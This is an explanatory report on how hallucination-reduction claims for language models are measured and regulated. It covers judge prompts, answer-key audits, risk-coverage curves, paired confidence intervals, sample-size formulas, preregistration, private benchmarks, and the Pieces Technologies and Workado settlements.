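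The grading prompt made a large difference in Sun's tests. With one judge, a more detailed prompt raised the unmodified model's score from 59% to 83%. (Sun's text gives this effect as 7 points, but the table shows 24.) The trained adapter's gain of 1.0 point shrank to 0.5 on answers of similar length and became a loss of 2.2 when Sun left out refusals, but with so few questions, all three figures could be due to chance.

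Dubanowska and colleagues propose guidelines meant to show whether a detector responds to falsehood or to something that merely accompanies it. They recommend testing whether the detector gives logically consistent results, for example when sentences are negated, a test that SAPLMA failed. They also recommend having the detector mark the wrong part of an answer, which it could not do if it had only learned to recognise the task. These tests suit probes that supposedly detect truth from a model's internal activity. They make less sense for semantic entropy, which measures only disagreement among a model's sampled answers.

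Both lists deal with training data, but the Samsung requirement is stricter. A method can train on none of a benchmark's questions and still learn the benchmark's format or the style of its false answers. Testing on a separate dataset would reveal this, which Sun's overlap percentage would not detect.

Neither study fully meets the other's standard. Dubanowska and colleagues used a single judge to label their SQuAD answers. Sun asks for confidence intervals "for all claims" but gives none for DoLa, contrastive decoding or inference-time intervention.

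### Auditing the answer key

Even a perfect judge will give wrong grades if the reference answers are wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors came from faulty questions or reference answers.

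The problem was worst in a benchmark of questions about images, where the researchers threw out 352 of 600 questions as ambiguous or otherwise faulty. The three reading comprehension benchmarks lost between 16% and 34% of their questions, largely because it was hard to list every acceptable answer. SQuAD 2.0 deliberately includes unanswerable questions. One question in it is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because a worker had replaced "is" with "isn't" to make it unanswerable.

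Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the benchmark can't reliably show that a fix cut a model's error rate from 3% to 1.5%. The audit method takes little labor because people read only the disputed questions, but it misses any mistake that all the models share with the key.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows whether a fix improved a model's answers or only made it answer fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a researcher withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold t and calculates:

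coverage(t) = answers with confidence of at least t / all questions

risk(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / answers with confidence of at least t

Raising t from 0 to 1 traces the curve. The table gives three points on the curves of an imaginary model and two fixes. Each figure is the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong.

| Questions answered | Original model | With fix A | With fix B |
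|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 14% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% | 7% |

Suppose the original model answers 90% of questions. The developer of fix A sets it to answer 70% and reports that the error rate fell from 33% to 21%. The developer of fix B keeps it answering 90% and reports a fall from 33% to 25%. Fix A shows the larger drop but achieves nothing, because the original model would have the same error rate if it also skipped its least confident answers. Fix B has a lower error rate than the original model at every level of coverage, meaning the share of questions answered.

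Some systems have no adjustable threshold. A model trained to refuse, for example, may give only one point on the graph. A researcher can still compare that point with the original model's curve at the same coverage.

Sun's tests of contrastive decoding show why the comparison is needed. If an uninformative reply counts as unanswered, the weakest setting answered 76% of questions and got about 13% of those wrong, while the strongest answered 42% and got about 5% of those wrong. Sun did not test how the unmodified model would do if it answered only the 42% of questions it was most confident about, so a plain confidence threshold might have worked just as well.

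Two curves can cross, so one system is better at 50% coverage and the other at 90%. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, but the system with the better area can be worse at the coverage a particular user needs.

### How many questions does a test need?

TruthfulQA's 817 questions are usually too few to detect a two-point improvement. The calculation starts by comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their average scores, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. This pairing removes much of the noise because both models face the same easy and hard questions.

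Score each question +1 if the fix corrected a wrong answer, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 if nothing changed. With b questions fixed, c broken and n in total:

change = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Sun's adapter fixed 72 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and broke 88:

change = −16 / 817 = −2.0 points

standard error = √(160 − 256/817) / 817 = 1.55 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −5.0 to +1.1 points. Sun got almost the same interval, −4.9 to +1.1, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results. The adapter may therefore have done some harm, had no effect or helped slightly.

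If Sun had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been about 2.4 points. Getting it back down to 1.55 would have taken nearly two and a half times as many questions. A paper that reports only two average scores leaves out the counts needed for the paired calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for such results, which also uses only the questions whose outcome changed.

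Before running a test, a researcher can estimate how many questions it needs. Let d be the share of questions whose outcome changes, and δ the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The adapter changed the outcome of 160 questions out of 817, so d is 0.196. Detecting a two-point effect then takes about 3,800 questions, so SimpleQA, with 4,326, is just large enough. A one-point effect would take about 15,000 questions and a five-point effect about 600. A fix that changes fewer outcomes needs a smaller test. If only 5% of outcomes changed, about 1,000 questions would be enough to detect a two-point effect.

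At the adapter's rate of changed answers, the same formula gives a detection limit of about 4.3 points for 817 questions and nearly 9 for 200. Sun's published limit of 4.8 points therefore fits only the larger test.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 200 questions and the same rate of changed answers, a gain must exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 2 points, the test will usually miss it, and any significant gain it does show will be at least three times too large. Readers who see only the significant results will greatly overestimate the gain.

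Testing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tries 15 useless methods and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, there is about a 32% chance that at least one will. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

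Researchers can also overstate the size of a test. Asking 100 questions in five wordings each gives 500 answers, but they are not independent, because a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions. It cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a published margin of ±2 points should be between about ±3.3 and ±5.

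### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the questions, the grading rules and the main comparison before running the test. It stops researchers from trying several judges or thresholds and reporting only the most favourable result. The Stanford legal study preregistered its questions, but this seems to be rare in hallucination research.

*A Calibrated Instrument* adapts a method by Kaplan that includes several safeguards. One is a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them must be noise, so a fix has to produce a larger difference. Another is a positive control, a change already known to have an effect, which checks that the test can detect one.

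Kaplan also set equivalence bounds in advance, which define the range of differences small enough to count as no difference. With bounds of −2 and +2 points, for example, a researcher can conclude that a fix makes no practical difference only if the whole confidence interval lies between them. The adapter's interval of −5.0 to +1.1 extends below −2, so Sun's test doesn't show that the adapter is harmless or that it is harmful.

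Preregistration is inexpensive, but it makes unexpected findings harder to follow up, because researchers must label them as exploratory and test them again. It is also easy to evade, since a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan the next day, whereas a drug company can't know the results of a trial before it recruits patients. The registration is more convincing if someone else writes the questions after the plan is registered, or if the plan covers a model that is not yet available.

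### Private questions and independent tests

Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't check the questions for errors. Vendrow and colleagues could audit 15 benchmarks only because the questions and answers were public. If a company's private test contains faulty questions, its customers may never find out.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues examined 26 benchmarks in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) and listed 57 ways in which they could mislead users, along with 196 countermeasures. One risk is that a developer who can run a benchmark as often as they like could test many versions of a model and release the one that happened to score best, even without seeing the questions. The researchers estimate that the safety benchmark AILuminate reduces this risk by 70% by restricting when developers can run it. WinoGrande,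 an older test of common sense, has no such restriction.

These estimates rest on expert judgment. When five of the researchers separately assessed another benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. McGregor and colleagues accept that public benchmarks are often better for research, because scientists can study individual errors and repeat one another's work. They recommend the stricter measures for benchmarks that people use to decide whether a model is fit for a real task.

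The owner of a private test can still allow some checking by publishing part of the question set, as Artificial Analysis does, letting an independent auditor read the whole set, or publishing each set after retiring it. Complete secrecy is difficult anyway, since testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

Re-running the test independently is the strongest check, because it does not rely on the developer's own outputs. It also takes the most work. Testing a model with and without a fix on 3,800 questions, with two judges, requires 7,600 answers and 15,200 grades, and people must also grade a sample. The tester also needs access to the system, which Thomson Reuters at first refused the Stanford researchers.

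### The Texas case against Pieces Technologies

In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and as quoted, neither includes the unit the errors are counted against. One error per 100,000 sentences would be a much higher error rate than one per 100,000 summaries, because a summary usually contains several sentences.

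Even if checkers found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

The state alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate correctly. There was no fine. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the main duties:

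- When Pieces advertises a figure for the accuracy of its AI, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests them.
- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses, including risks to patients.
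- It must document the kinds of data and models used to train its products.

The settlement terms run for five years. Rangel (2024) adds in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the state will monitor compliance periodically. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could end the agreement after one year if the company asked.

The settlement's disclosure rule would expose a vague definition or a missing total, the first item in the checklist. But the settlement sets no maximum hallucination rate, and Pieces can comply with the rule without publishing any outputs for others to grade.

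### Later cases and rules

In 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The case did not concern hallucination, but Workado's accuracy claim similarly failed to replicate. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that the company advertised 98% accuracy, while independent testing found 53% on general content. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*, the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing. The company had claimed that the training data included blog posts, and testing the tool on blog posts might have exposed the problem before it went on sale.

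The final order, approved that August, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". The company must keep that evidence and send the FTC compliance reports. CyberScoop notes that Workado must store its test data for later review, so regulators can inspect it but the public can't.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC has cut back on cases about AI capabilities themselves but still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their models away from accuracy. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposal does not treat hallucinations alone as illegal.

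Italy has focused on warnings. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI without finding that they had broken the law. The companies agreed to place permanent warnings about hallucination below their chat windows and to warn customers before they register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. Users who read the warnings will know to check the answers, but the warnings don't help them check a company's claim that it has reduced errors.

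The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must state a system's accuracy levels and how they were measured. This duty does not apply yet, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes a July 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, but does not prescribe a particular test.

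For now, US companies must not make deceptive accuracy claims, but only Pieces and Workado have detailed duties to explain figures or keep test data. None of these cases or rules specifically requires the proposed simple baselines, second dataset, two judges, risk-coverage curve, preregistration or public raw outputs.
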